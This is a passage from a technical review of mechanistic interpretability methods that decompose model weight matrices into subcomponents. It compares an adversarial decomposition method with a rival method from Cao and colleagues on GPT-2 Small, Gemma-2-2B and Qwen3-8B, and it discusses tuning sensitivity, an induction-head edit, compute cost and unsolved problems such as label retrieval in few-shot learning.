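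| Matrix | Odd one out: adversarial / Cao and colleagues | Editing ratio: adversarial / Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, MLP input | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.9 / 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.20 / 0.62 | 0.5 / 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, W_O | 0.22 / 0.57 | 0.9 / 6.7 |

Ignoring weakly important subcomponents had made the four-layer model's results easier to interpret. On the two larger models, it raised the adversarial method's score to at most 0.26.

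The comparison may understate what the adversarial method can do. Cao and colleagues used the same loss coefficients for it in all three models and trained on 2 billion tokens. The four-layer study used about 13 billion, and its researchers advise retuning for each model. A minimality term that is too strong makes the decomposition collapse, and one that is too weak leaves too many subcomponents active. The learning rates of both the decomposition and the adversary also need careful tuning. The result is still a serious criticism, because a method that fails without such tuning is hard to use on a large model.

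The rival method links each subcomponent to a feature of the residual stream and trains the active subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's own output, which is a more direct training signal than the model's final output. It also drops the requirements that the subcomponents add up to the original matrix and that the inactive ones be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues still think the second requirement could be useful, but when they added a random version of it to a related method, that method's odd-one-out score on the Qwen matrix fell from 0.60 to 0.22.

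They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. In one induction head, they found a query subcomponent for names and a key subcomponent for tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern on a name-completion prompt, so subcomponents can be used to edit a QK circuit. But the key subcomponent detects that a token follows a name, not which name, so it doesn't capture the matching that lets an induction head choose between "Mary" and "John".

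The computation required is another obstacle. In the four-layer study, the network that predicts importances has about 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

None of these studies decomposes few-shot learning in a large model. The four-layer study traces circuits for pronouns and brackets, and Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix of Qwen3-8B. Label retrieval would be a much harder test, since Gao and Gao found that it involves many heads across many layers. The current grouping method is also poorly suited to label retrieval. It groups subcomponents that the model needs at the same token, so it can miss a circuit whose queries and keys act at different positions, as in an induction head.
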